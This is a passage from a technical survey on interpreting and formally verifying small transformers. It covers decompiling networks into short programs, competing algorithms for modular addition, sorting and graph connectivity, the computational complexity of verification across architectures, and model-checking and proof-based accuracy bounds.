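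The full program is far too long to read. Consider a network with four heads per layer that starts with two variables, the symbol and the position. Each head makes a new version of both, which brings the total to ten. The method also tries to split the feed-forward layer into separate functions, one for each variable, which doubles the total to 20. The number of variables grows tenfold with every layer, so by the fourth layer there are 2,000, and each head needs a select line for every pair of them. The program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

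### From 16 million lines to three

To find the lines that matter, the method gives every connection in the network a gate, and replaces the connection with a constant when its gate closes. It trains the gates to keep the output close to the original network's while leaving as few gates open as possible, and fits the fixed divisors for layer normalization at the same time. It avoids writing out all 16 million lines by first removing connections between whole heads and layers, then separating the remaining connections into individual routes and pruning those, and finally pruning the select lines.

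The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives, simple operations from a prepared list. One primitive selects positions that hold the same symbol as the current position, another selects the position just before it, and a third turns the largest entry of a list into 1 and the rest into 0. The method accepts a primitive only if the program still agrees with the network often enough. It found primitives for 34% of the select operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions. For the rest, people have to interpret the tables or sample outputs themselves.

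For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, both the one-layer and the four-layer network came down to the same three lines:

1. Average the symbols over all positions, which gives each character's share of the string.
2. Use each character's share as its score.
3. Apply softmax to the scores, so that the character with the highest score becomes the answer.

If we ignore the start and end symbols, the shares for the string `abbcb` are 1/5 for a, 3/5 for b and 1/5 for c, so the answer is b. The program is correct because all the shares have the same denominator, so the largest share belongs to the most frequent character.

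The program for copying a string without repeated symbols uses two attention steps. The first labels each position with the symbol before it. The second finds the position whose label matches the symbol just written, and copies the symbol at that position. Zhou and colleagues had proposed this algorithm.

Another program handles brackets nested at most four deep. It has to check whether fewer than four brackets are still open, but averaging gives it only each symbol's share of the string, and a single bracket's share depends on the string's length. The program therefore uses the special start symbol, which occurs exactly once and so has the same share as a single bracket. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the start symbol's share.

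### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalization on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program's output matched the network's on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. An input counted as a match only if the two outputs agreed at every position on which the network had been trained.

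| Kind of task | Networks that generalized to longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The table counts the network that generalized best on each task. The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols, which are also the tasks outside C-RASP. The pattern supports the idea that transformers generalize to longer inputs when they have learned a short program.

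The link between generalizing and being decompilable is less regular across repeated training runs. The researchers trained ten networks on each algorithmic task, each from different random starting weights. On copying strings that contain no repeated pairs of symbols, all ten networks generalized, but the researchers could decompile only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two of the ten, although none had generalized.

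A network that the method fails to decompile may still have a short program. The method worked for brackets nested at most 2, 4 and 12 deep but not at most 3 deep, although a program for depth 3 should be no harder to write. In the depth-3 network, replacing layer normalization with a fixed divisor changed the behavior too much. The same problem explains the other four failures among the languages with good length generalization.

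One of those four was the flip-flop language, which no C-RASP program recognizes. The network still scored 100% at every tested length, perhaps because the random test strings were too easy. The failed decompilation was more consistent with the theory than the test score was.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether networks that fail on long inputs follow a readable program on short ones. They took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on longer ones, and looked for a readable program that matched each network's behavior up to 50 symbols. This worked for three. The other three were still too complicated to decompile, despite their accuracy at those lengths.

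Programs can also be easier than circuits to compare between networks. After pruning, the ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different sets of connections among them, but all ten gave the same program. The program does not record which head or layer performs a step, so differences in layout do not affect it.

### What 90% agreement leaves unproved

At the 90% threshold, a program may disagree with its network on one random input in ten. The final programs agreed with their networks 95% of the time on average. A short program that agrees this often helps people recognize an algorithm, but it does not verify the network.

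On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, the one-layer network trained to find the most frequent character was right 98.4% of the time, and the four-layer network was right 99.7% of the time. The three-line program is right whenever one character is the most frequent, so it gives a different answer from each network on the strings that network gets wrong. A proof that the program meets the specification therefore does not apply to these networks, because they do not always meet it.

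People who need only the algorithm can discard the network and keep the program, which is better at the task. If they need the network itself, someone has to bound the effect of everything that pruning removed, which for the one-layer network means 53 lines and the changing divisor in layer normalization. The need to bound such effects also weakened Gross and colleagues' accuracy guarantees for small transformers.

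Transformer Programs have the opposite problem. Their code comes directly from the network's discrete choices, so the parts people do not understand stay in the program, which can run to 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could test the code on every small input or pass it to an automatic solver, but they could not explain how it ranks values by frequency.

D-RASP may eventually allow both kinds of check. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP programs compute exactly what C-RASP programs compute if they round their intermediate results, meet a condition on their weights and do not use positions. Existing software can check properties of C-RASP programs, so it could in principle check an extracted program of this kind on inputs of every length.

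## Why one architecture can learn several algorithms

In some experiments, networks with the same architecture and perfect scores on ordinary tests have learned different algorithms, depending on their initial weights or training data. A designer therefore can't always know from the architecture which algorithm to look for, although the ten networks that Huang and colleagues trained to find the most frequent character all gave the same program.

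### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms. Both start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With twelve numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 lies at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.866), and 3 lies at 90°, or (0, 1).

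The clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs two formulas from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.5 · 0 + 0.866 · 1 = 0.866,

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = −0.866 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5.

The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30°, so the answer is 1. These formulas multiply a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs and it multiplies those weights by information from the inputs.

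The pizza algorithm avoids multiplication:

1. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is (0.25, 0.067). It lies at 15°.
2. Double the angle, which gives 30°.
3. Answer with the number nearest that direction, which is 1.

This works because the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the center, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°. A network can approximately double an angle using only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In the example, the new horizontal coordinate is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, and the same formula with the axes turned by 45° gives a vertical coordinate of 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at 27°, and the nearest number is still 1.

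The two algorithms give each possible answer c a different score. If θ is the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c)),

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

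They then varied the strength of attention from 0, where every position gets the same weight, to 1, which is ordinary attention. As the strength rose, networks shifted fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. In wider networks the shift came at a higher strength. The researchers attributed this to extra width helping the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is still a single number.

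This is weaker evidence that architecture selects the algorithm than it first appeared, because the analysis covered only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks did so. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem splits one modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be computed using the factors 7 and 13. Modulo 7, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. Modulo 13, it is 11 + 12 = 23, which reduces to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders is 10, which matches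 101 − 91.

No such split exists for 59, which is prime. But each hidden unit in the first layer still gives a rough clue, because it is active when the answer belongs to a group of neighboring numbers on one of the circles. Combining clues from several circles identifies the answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the circles are chosen at random, a number proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from all the others with high probability. In trained clock, pizza and plain feedforward networks, the number of circles grew with n in this way. With n = 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders.

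This description is very broad because the proof that hidden units respond to groups of nearby numbers assumes only that each unit's response follows a wave around a circle. Two networks with such units will almost inevitably fit the description, however they combine the two inputs.

For *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and compared what the hidden units store. In their model, each hidden unit in the first layer adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b. If both waves peak at the same number, the units together store only the midpoint of the two inputs, as in the pizza algorithm. If the peaks are unrelated, the units store the two inputs separately. The units don't store the clock algorithm's sum of angles in either case.

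The peaks mostly matched both in networks with constant attention and in networks with ordinary attention. Even a clock network that Zhong and colleagues published stored midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

Attention still has some effect. The two kinds of network differed slightly but reliably in how well their peaks matched. They differed considerably, though with some overlap, on one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures, which compares how strongly each input influences the scores. A few units in the networks with ordinary attention responded directly to a + b. How the inputs entered the network mattered more. When a feedforward network received the two points side by side instead of added together, its hidden units stored both points.

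### Which description a proof needs

Someone verifying one of these networks can describe it as adding modulo 59, combining information from several circles, taking midpoints and doubling angles, or applying a particular list of weights. The more abstract descriptions fit more networks, which helps in recognizing an algorithm, but they leave out facts that a proof needs. For example, the network with only one circle followed the pizza algorithm but got two thirds of the sums wrong. A proof of correctness therefore has to use the network's actual circles and show that the right answer always gets the highest score.

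With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 pairs, so a computer can simply test them all. A detailed description becomes valuable when there are too many inputs to run. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, showed how such a description can replace testing for one part of a pizza network, the feedforward layer that doubles the angle. Each hidden unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total approximates the integral

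∫ max(0, cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(θ(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, apart from the midpoint's distance from the center.

The error of this approximation depends on the spacing of the rectangles, which can be calculated from the weights. Yip and colleagues could therefore bound the error for all inputs without running the network, in time proportional to the number of weights. For the four circles of their main network, the bounds were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Bounds this loose confirm that the layer does roughly what the description says, but they do not prove that the right answer always gets the highest score.

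They also found that the clock formula fits this pizza network's final scores better than the pizza formula does, explaining 98% of their variation instead of 86%. Most hidden units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave raises the right answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weak. A proof based on the pizza formula alone would therefore underestimate the network on these pairs.

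### Two ways to sort

Clock and pizza networks give the same answers, so the dispute is only about how to describe them, but in sorting, the algorithm a network learns affects its answers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers that differed only in their random initial weights to sort 16 different whole numbers. The networks had one attention head per layer and no positional encodings, and they saw the same training data in the same order.

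The researchers compared networks that all sorted 16 random numbers perfectly. When they switched off the second attention layer, some networks, which they call single-stage solutions, still sorted perfectly. The rest, which they call two-stage solutions, got almost no sequence right. On longer inputs, single-stage networks failed, while two-stage networks stayed almost perfect, even when the input contained every number in the vocabulary.

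One attention layer is enough for sorting in principle. To write the next number, the network has to find the smallest input that is larger than the number it has just written. A single-stage network spreads its attention over several inputs just above that number, and its later layers seem to pick one of them. This becomes harder when the inputs are close together. If K numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap between neighbors in sorted order is

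(N + 1)/(K + 1).

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for 16 numbers, about 2 for 128 numbers, and exactly 1 for all 256. Long inputs therefore have mostly small gaps, which are rare in short inputs.

Even at the training length, single-stage networks make errors on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 40 to 55, while two-stage networks sort them correctly. In one experiment, single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers got 89% of the numbers right on such runs. Random sampling would produce such a run about once in 10³⁹ inputs, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem. Gradient descent produced this flawed solution, whereas Papazov and colleagues built their wrong controllers by hand.

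Most two-stage networks use their layers differently depending on the gap between the current number and the next one. When the gap is 1, many get the next number right even without the second attention layer, but for larger gaps they depend on it. At gaps of 20 or more, forcing the second attention layer to attend to a different number nearly always made the network output that number, while doing the same to the first layer's direct contribution almost never did. At medium gaps, the layers appear to work together. The first layer's attention gives a rough upper limit, and the second layer concentrates on inputs between the current number and that limit. At these medium gaps, the second layer attended most strongly to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

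The researchers could choose the outcome by changing the typical size of the initial weights in one layer. They trained 100 networks for each setting:

| Initial scale, layer 1 | Initial scale, layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that larger initial weights in a layer produce larger gradients, which makes that layer develop first. If the first layer solves the task alone, little error remains to drive learning in the second. Initial weight size gives imperfect control over which algorithm a network learns, because some networks with larger initial weights in the second layer generalized less well than ordinary two-stage networks.

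### When the simpler solution generalizes better

The pattern reversed when the researchers trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096. On this task, single-stage networks generalized better to longer inputs than networks with more layers.

The two solutions again failed on different inputs. Two-stage networks made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer inputs. Single-stage networks handled these better but had more trouble with duplicates. Suppose the minimum has attention score s₁, and n copies of the next number each have score s₂. Softmax gives the minimum more weight than all the copies together only if

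s₁ − s₂ > log n,

so the required lead grows with the number of copies. The extra layer may help two-stage networks make such fine distinctions, though the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis. On a third task, paying out an amount by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, but the link was weaker than in sorting.

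A solution that uses fewer layers therefore does not always generalize better. How well it generalizes depends on whether its errors fall on inputs that become common as length grows. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's argument for few states is consistent with this, because it relies on an architecture that leaves few rules to choose from. But when training picks the simpler of two available solutions, this is a reason not to assume that the solution will keep working on longer inputs.

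### How training graphs can teach a shortcut

Training data can have as much influence as initialization. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. Networks trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they almost never got every pair right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node is joined to every other).

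The researchers first calculated how far such a network can see. They used a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its results to the existing information instead of adding them to it. At the start, each node has information about its direct neighbors, at distance 1. One attention layer extends this to distance 3:

1. A node can attend to any node whose known region overlaps its own. Two regions of radius 1 can overlap if their centers are up to 2 steps apart.
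2. The node then receives the other node's region, which reaches 1 step further.

Each later layer also triples the distance, so L layers reach 3^L steps, while a message-passing network gains only one step per layer. The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 steps apart, which two layers can just reach (3² = 9), so the failure on chains was not due to a lack of capacity.

Ye and colleagues proved that the simplified model with L layers can be correct on every graph of diameter up to 3^L, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. They also proved that if the weights are non-negative and the graph has enough nodes, every setting of the weights fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained models matched this limit even without the restriction on weights. Two-layer models were more than 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 steps apart, three-layer models were equally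 accurate up to 27 steps, and neither was reliable beyond its limit.

To explain the failure, the researchers looked at models that treat all nodes alike, however they are numbered. They proved that each layer's weights then split into two parts:

- **The local part** passes information only along edges. Over several layers it counts the walks of each length between two nodes, and the nodes are connected if any count is above zero. This is a correct algorithm up to distance 3^L.
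- **The global part** adds up information from all nodes and ignores who is joined to whom. In effect it counts each node's neighbors and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many. This usually works on random graphs but fails on two separate cliques.

Early in training both parts grow, because both raise the scores of connected pairs. Later, graphs with separate pieces shrink the global part, because it wrongly connects nodes in different pieces. Connected pairs more than 3^L steps apart make it grow, because the local part cannot reach them and only the global part can reduce the error. If the shrinking effect is strong enough, the global part disappears. The proof assumes non-negative weights that already have this two-part form.

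The remedy is to remove graphs whose diameter exceeds 3^L from the training data. In a one-layer model, this left nearly all the weight in the local part. It also worked for ordinary two-layer transformers, which generalized to the ten-node chains and did better on cliques when trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9.

The training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer model, whose limit is 3, did best when the training graphs had diameters up to 3. With a maximum of 2 it failed on longer test chains, and with a maximum of 4 it struggled on both short and long chains, although a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm. Shallow training graphs had also hidden the breadth-first search error that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found. Adding layers alone does not solve the problem, because it raises the limit without supplying graphs that reach it. Networks with more layers but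 the original training data still failed on chains and cliques.

### How much the architecture decides

None of these studies varied architecture, initialization and data together, so their results don't show exactly how much each one affects which algorithm is learned. The architecture sets limits that the other two cannot change, such as the 3^L limit for the simplified model with non-negative weights. Within those limits, a small change in initialization scale raised the share of two-stage sorting networks from 0% to 100%, and training on different graphs made a model succeed on chains instead of failing.

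Changing the architecture can have just as large an effect on which algorithm a network learns. In the sorting experiments, every network was two-stage when each number's internal representation had 32 dimensions, and no network was two-stage at 80 dimensions. Adding a second attention head to each layer removed the failure on long inputs. In one experiment with two heads, every network was single-stage, yet all generalized. Networks with two heads and only one layer also generalized. For modular addition, a one-layer feedforward network that receives each number as a separate on-or-off input uses all 29 possible circles, while one-layer networks that learn their own representation of the numbers use only a few.

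Initialization can also undo an architecture's advantage. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 four-layer networks to sort, with one attention head per layer. With equal initial scales, every network used at least two attention layers and generalized to longer inputs. When they halved the initial scale of the last three layers, 14 of the 50 used only the first layer, and those failed on long inputs.

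A verifier therefore has to inspect each trained network, even if others with the same architecture have turned out to be correct. Once researchers know which algorithms the architecture can learn, telling them apart can be quick. Switching off one attention layer shows which kind of sorting solution a network has learned, and splitting the weights into local and global parts shows how much a connectivity model relies on counting neighbors.

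## How hard it is to verify each kind of network automatically

Inspecting every trained network by hand would be slow, so it would help if a program could check them. How much it can check depends on the network's architecture and on how precisely the network stores numbers.

### The question behind most checks

The basic question is whether any input makes a network do something forbidden. For a network that accepts or rejects strings, the simplest version is whether it accepts any string at all, which theorists call the emptiness or satisfiability problem.

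Many safety checks reduce to this question. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, give the example of a network that should accept a text only if a value immediately follows every key. To verify this, we look for a text that the network accepts although a key has no value immediately after it. Similarly, to confirm that a spam filter always rejects messages with a certain combination of suspicious words, we look for one that contains them all and still gets through.

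Checking whether two networks are equivalent also reduces to checking emptiness, which is whether a network accepts no strings. Two networks are equivalent if a third, built to accept exactly the strings on which they disagree, accepts nothing. Emptiness reduces to equivalence as well, because a network accepts nothing if it is equivalent to one that rejects every string. So if emptiness is hard to decide for some architecture, equivalence is hard too.

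An ideal verifier would always finish, never approve a network that violates the specification (soundness), and approve every network that meets it (completeness). A verification problem is undecidable if no program can do all three. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that the earlier methods for verifying transformers were all incomplete and many were also unsound.

### How architecture and precision change the difficulty

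The table shows how hard the basic question is for several kinds of network. Inputs can have any length unless the middle column gives a limit.

| Network | Restrictions | Difficulty of the basic question |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | None | Polynomial time |
| Feedforward network with ReLU units | Fixed number of inputs | NP-complete |
| Graph network with ReLU units | Fixed number of rounds, limited number of neighbors | Decidable |
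| Recurrent network | Fixed number of bits per value | In PSPACE |
| Diagonal state-space model | Fixed number of bits per value | PSPACE-complete |
| Hard-attention transformer | Attends only to earlier positions, and the earliest wins ties | In NEXPTIME |
| Hard-attention transformer | Attends only to earlier positions, and the latest wins ties | EXPSPACE-complete |
| State-space model | None on precision | Undecidable |
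| Softmax transformer | None on precision | Undecidable |

The names in the last column describe how the work grows with the size of the network in the worst case:

- **NP-complete:** a program can quickly check a proposed forbidden input, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
- **PSPACE-complete:** a moderate amount of memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time.
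- **NEXPTIME:** the shortest forbidden input may be exponentially long. For the hardest problems in this class, theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method exists.
- **EXPSPACE-complete:** every correct method needs an exponential amount of memory on some networks, and therefore at least exponential time.

**Feedforward networks.** Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), translate each ReLU unit into the condition that either its input z is at most 0 and its output is 0, or z is positive and the output is z. Everything else in the network is addition and multiplication by constants, so the whole network becomes a formula in linear real arithmetic, a logic for which a program can decide whether any statement is true.

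For example, a network with three ReLU units can compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, so the result is the larger of x₁ and x₂. A program can prove this by checking every combination of active and inactive units, because the network is linear within each combination. Three units have at most 2³ = 8 combinations, but 100 units could have 2^100, which makes large networks hard to verify. The same logic can express that a network sorts its inputs, that a loan decision ignores gender, or that a small network always classifies inputs the same way as a large one.

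**Graph networks.** If a graph network runs for L rounds and each node has at most d neighbors, a node's output depends on at most 1 + d + d² + … + d^L nodes. These nodes can be connected in only finitely many ways, and for each one the network unrolls into an ordinary feedforward network that a program can check. Without a limit on the number of neighbors, there are infinitely many cases to check.

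**Recurrent networks and state-space models.** In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) proved that whether a state-space model accepts at least one input is undecidable if the model's precision is unlimited or grows with the logarithm of the input length. Their proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that is as powerful as a Turing machine. The input string lists the machine's steps, such as "add one to the first counter". One layer of the model adds up these changes to find the counters' values at every step, and the rest of the model checks that each step was allowed. The model accepts a string only if it records a complete run that reaches the final state, so deciding whether the model accepts at least one string would solve the halting problem.

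With a fixed number of bits, the counters can hold only finitely many values. A program can then search for an accepted string one symbol at a time, storing only the model's current state and the number of steps taken. This search needs little memory but may visit exponentially many states. It also works for recurrent networks with fixed precision, since they are finite-state machines too, though usually enormous ones.

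**Hard-attention transformers.** A hard-attention head copies from one position instead of averaging, so only finitely many values can arise inside the network, however long the input is. This makes the basic question decidable, but *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that it is EXPSPACE-complete.

The difficulty is that a small transformer can demand an enormous input. Consider strings of the form

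`0000a#0001b#0010c#…#1111b#`

in which each block begins with a four-digit binary number. At every `#`, attention can find the previous `#` and check that the number has increased by one. A transformer that handles N digits this way only has to compare N pairs of digits, but the string must have 2^N blocks.

A string can contain many such rows, one after another. For each block, attention can find the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is the cell directly above it in the previous row. The transformer can therefore check each step of a computer whose memory fills one row. If each row can hold a 1,024-digit binary number, the transformer can be built to accept only strings in which the computer counts from zero to the largest such number. The shortest string it accepts then has at least 2^1024 rows.

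This construction depends on finding the latest matching position. A head that attends only to earlier positions and picks the earliest match can tell that something has occurred before, but it cannot look up the latest entry. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that the basic question is in NEXPTIME if every head is restricted in this way. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) reports that softmax transformers with finite precision recognize the same languages as these more limited transformers. This does not settle how hard the softmax networks are to verify, because an equivalent hard-attention network could be much larger.

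A transformer's compactness also makes comparisons of verification time between architectures misleading. For some languages that a small hard-attention transformer recognizes, the smallest recurrent network is exponentially larger, and the smallest finite-state machine is doubly exponentially larger. Verifying a finite-state machine takes time polynomial in its size, but the machine may be too large to write down.

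**Softmax transformers.** *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without a limit on precision, the basic question is undecidable even for very simple softmax transformers with two attention layers, no positional encodings and no restriction on which positions a head can attend to. These networks ignore the order of the symbols, but they can compare polynomials in the symbol counts.

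Uniform attention can multiply two counts. Suppose a string of ten symbols has two a's and three b's. The first layer computes the share of a's, 0.2, at every position. The network keeps this value at the three positions with b's and sets it to zero elsewhere. The second layer averages over all ten positions and gets 3 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.06, which is the share of a's times the share of b's. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one string can therefore amount to deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. The proof about C-RASP's length bound also uses such equations, but C-RASP needs repeated blocks to multiply, and uniform attention does not.

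A designer can make the problem decidable again by limiting the input length, since a program can then try every string. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that for a general class of transformers the problem is still NP-complete when complexity is measured against the limit itself. If the limit is written in digits, as in "at most 1,000,000 symbols", the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a few digits can express a very large limit.

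Another option is to do all arithmetic with a fixed number of bits. If the positional encodings also repeat periodically, the problem is in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary encodings, the problem remains decidable but is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME.

### Checking the bracket program at every length

These results describe the worst case, and many individual programs are much easier to verify. Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, even though emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP programs. It translates them into Lustre, in which every variable is an endless stream with one value per position. The bracket program becomes roughly this:

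```
opens   = (0 -> pre opens) + (if input = "(" then 1 else 0)
closes  = (0 -> pre closes) + (if input = ")" then 1 else 0)
bad     = opens < closes
badsum  = (0 -> pre badsum) + (if bad then 1 else 0)
accept  = (badsum = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

Here `pre` gives a variable's value at the previous position, and `0 ->` sets the starting value to zero, so a C-RASP count becomes a running total. Because Lustre streams never end, the translation adds an end marker after the string and fills the rest of the stream with a dummy symbol.

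A "check" statement gives a condition that must hold at every position for every input. To compare two C-RASP programs, the translation runs both on the same input stream and requires that both accept or both reject when the end marker arrives. Similar statements can check that one program accepts only strings that another accepts, or that a program accepts every string.

The Kind 2 model checker then tries to prove the condition or find an input that violates it. It uses SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution.

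Suppose we want to prove that the bracket program never accepts a string that ends with an opening bracket. An automatic proof by induction can go like this:

1. **First position.** If the first symbol is `(`, then `opens` is 1 and `closes` is 0, so the program does not accept.
2. **Later positions.** The solver looks for a step where the program reads `(` and accepts. After this step, `opens` must equal `closes`, so just before it there was one more closing bracket than opening brackets. This was a violation, which added 1 to `badsum`.
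3. **An impossible case.** To accept, the program needs `badsum` to be 0, so its value before the violation must have been −1. This can never happen in a real run, but nothing in the induction has ruled it out yet. Assuming more earlier steps does not help, because `badsum` could then have started at −2 or −3.
4. **A supporting fact.** `badsum` starts at zero and only ever grows by 0 or 1, so a separate induction proves that it is never negative. This removes the impossible case and completes the proof for every length.

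Facts like the one in step 4 are called invariants. A model checker can test short inputs for violations and search for useful invariants at the same time. If the property is false, the testing will find a violation given enough time and memory. If it is true, the search may find an invariant that proves it. Undecidability means that for some programs both go on forever. For example, proving that a program that encodes a polynomial equation accepts no string means proving that the equation has no solution. But programs for everyday tasks often have simple invariants, such as the fact that a count is never negative.

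### How long the checks took

Jiang and colleagues used the verifier to shorten programs for 18 tasks. Starting from a reference program, a random search found shorter programs that agreed with it on example strings. Kind 2 then checked whether each shorter program was equivalent to the reference on every string. If not, it returned a string on which they differed, and the search continued with that string added to the examples. The table shows the number of rounds and the total time for some of the tasks.

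| Task | Rounds | Search time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-length string of a's | 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Majority | 9 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 27 | 63.9 | 90.8 |
| Brackets nested at most three deep | 12 | No result within 300 s | No result within 300 s |

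The method succeeded on 15 of the 18 tasks, and verification on these took about two to four seconds per round. It succeeded on 11 tasks in a second experiment, where the program had to fit labeled examples and accept only strings that a reference program accepted.

The counterexamples mattered because a program could agree with the examples and still be wrong on other strings. When the search for a balanced-bracket program used only examples, the program it found was right on 99.5% of held-out strings. A program that passes the equivalence check agrees with the reference program on every string.

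Such a proof is useful only if the reference program is correct. Jiang and colleagues describe their majority program as accepting strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the version printed in their appendix accepts strings with at most as many a's as b's. This may be a misprint, but if someone used the printed version as the specification, Kind 2 would verify programs that perform the wrong task.

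These proofs are about short C-RASP programs found by random search, not trained transformers. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers only for comparison.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Researchers can also prove properties of a trained network without replacing it with a program. Gross and colleagues did this for transformers that output the largest of four numbers. Their proofs give a lower bound on accuracy, so they can be useful even when a network makes some errors.

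Each proof has two parts. The first is a written theorem that, for every transformer of this form, whatever its weights, a certain calculation gives a lower bound on its true accuracy. The second is running this calculation on a particular network's weights. If the researchers have misunderstood how the network works, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it is still correct.

The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy reduces all inputs to simpler ones. For example, the input 50, 12, 7, 30 has 50 as its largest number and 30 in the last position, where the network gives its answer. The proof shows that if the network is right on every related input that mixes 50 and 30 with only one of the other values, 12 or 7, it is also right on the original. Roughly speaking, attention averages the effects of 12 and 7, so together they can't cause more error than the worse of the two alone.

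The proof therefore only has to consider combinations of three values. With 64 possible numbers, there are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations, and this limit does not depend on the length of the input. Testing every input of ten numbers would take 64¹⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁸.

Shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three values, and this usually weakens the bound. Suppose a network's margin for the right answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we want its minimum while looking at only two variables at a time. The obvious method adds the minimum of f to the minimum of g, but these may occur at different values of y. For example:

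- When y = 1, f is 10 and g varies between −1 and 1 depending on z.
- When y = 2, f is 0 and g varies between 9 and 11.

The true minimum is 9, but the obvious method gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1. A better method first moves the average of g for each y into f, which makes f equal to 10 in both cases. The rest of g stays between −1 and 1, so the new bound is 10 − 1 = 9. In the experiments, this method raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same computation. It works when someone knows which parts of the network barely depend on which inputs.

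Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of their 151 networks. They measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behavior, given the proof's assumptions about the network's structure. Running every input leaves about 2^30 such numbers, the proof that guarantees 95.3% leaves 2^14, and the shorter proofs leave 2^12 or 2^13, so shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network.

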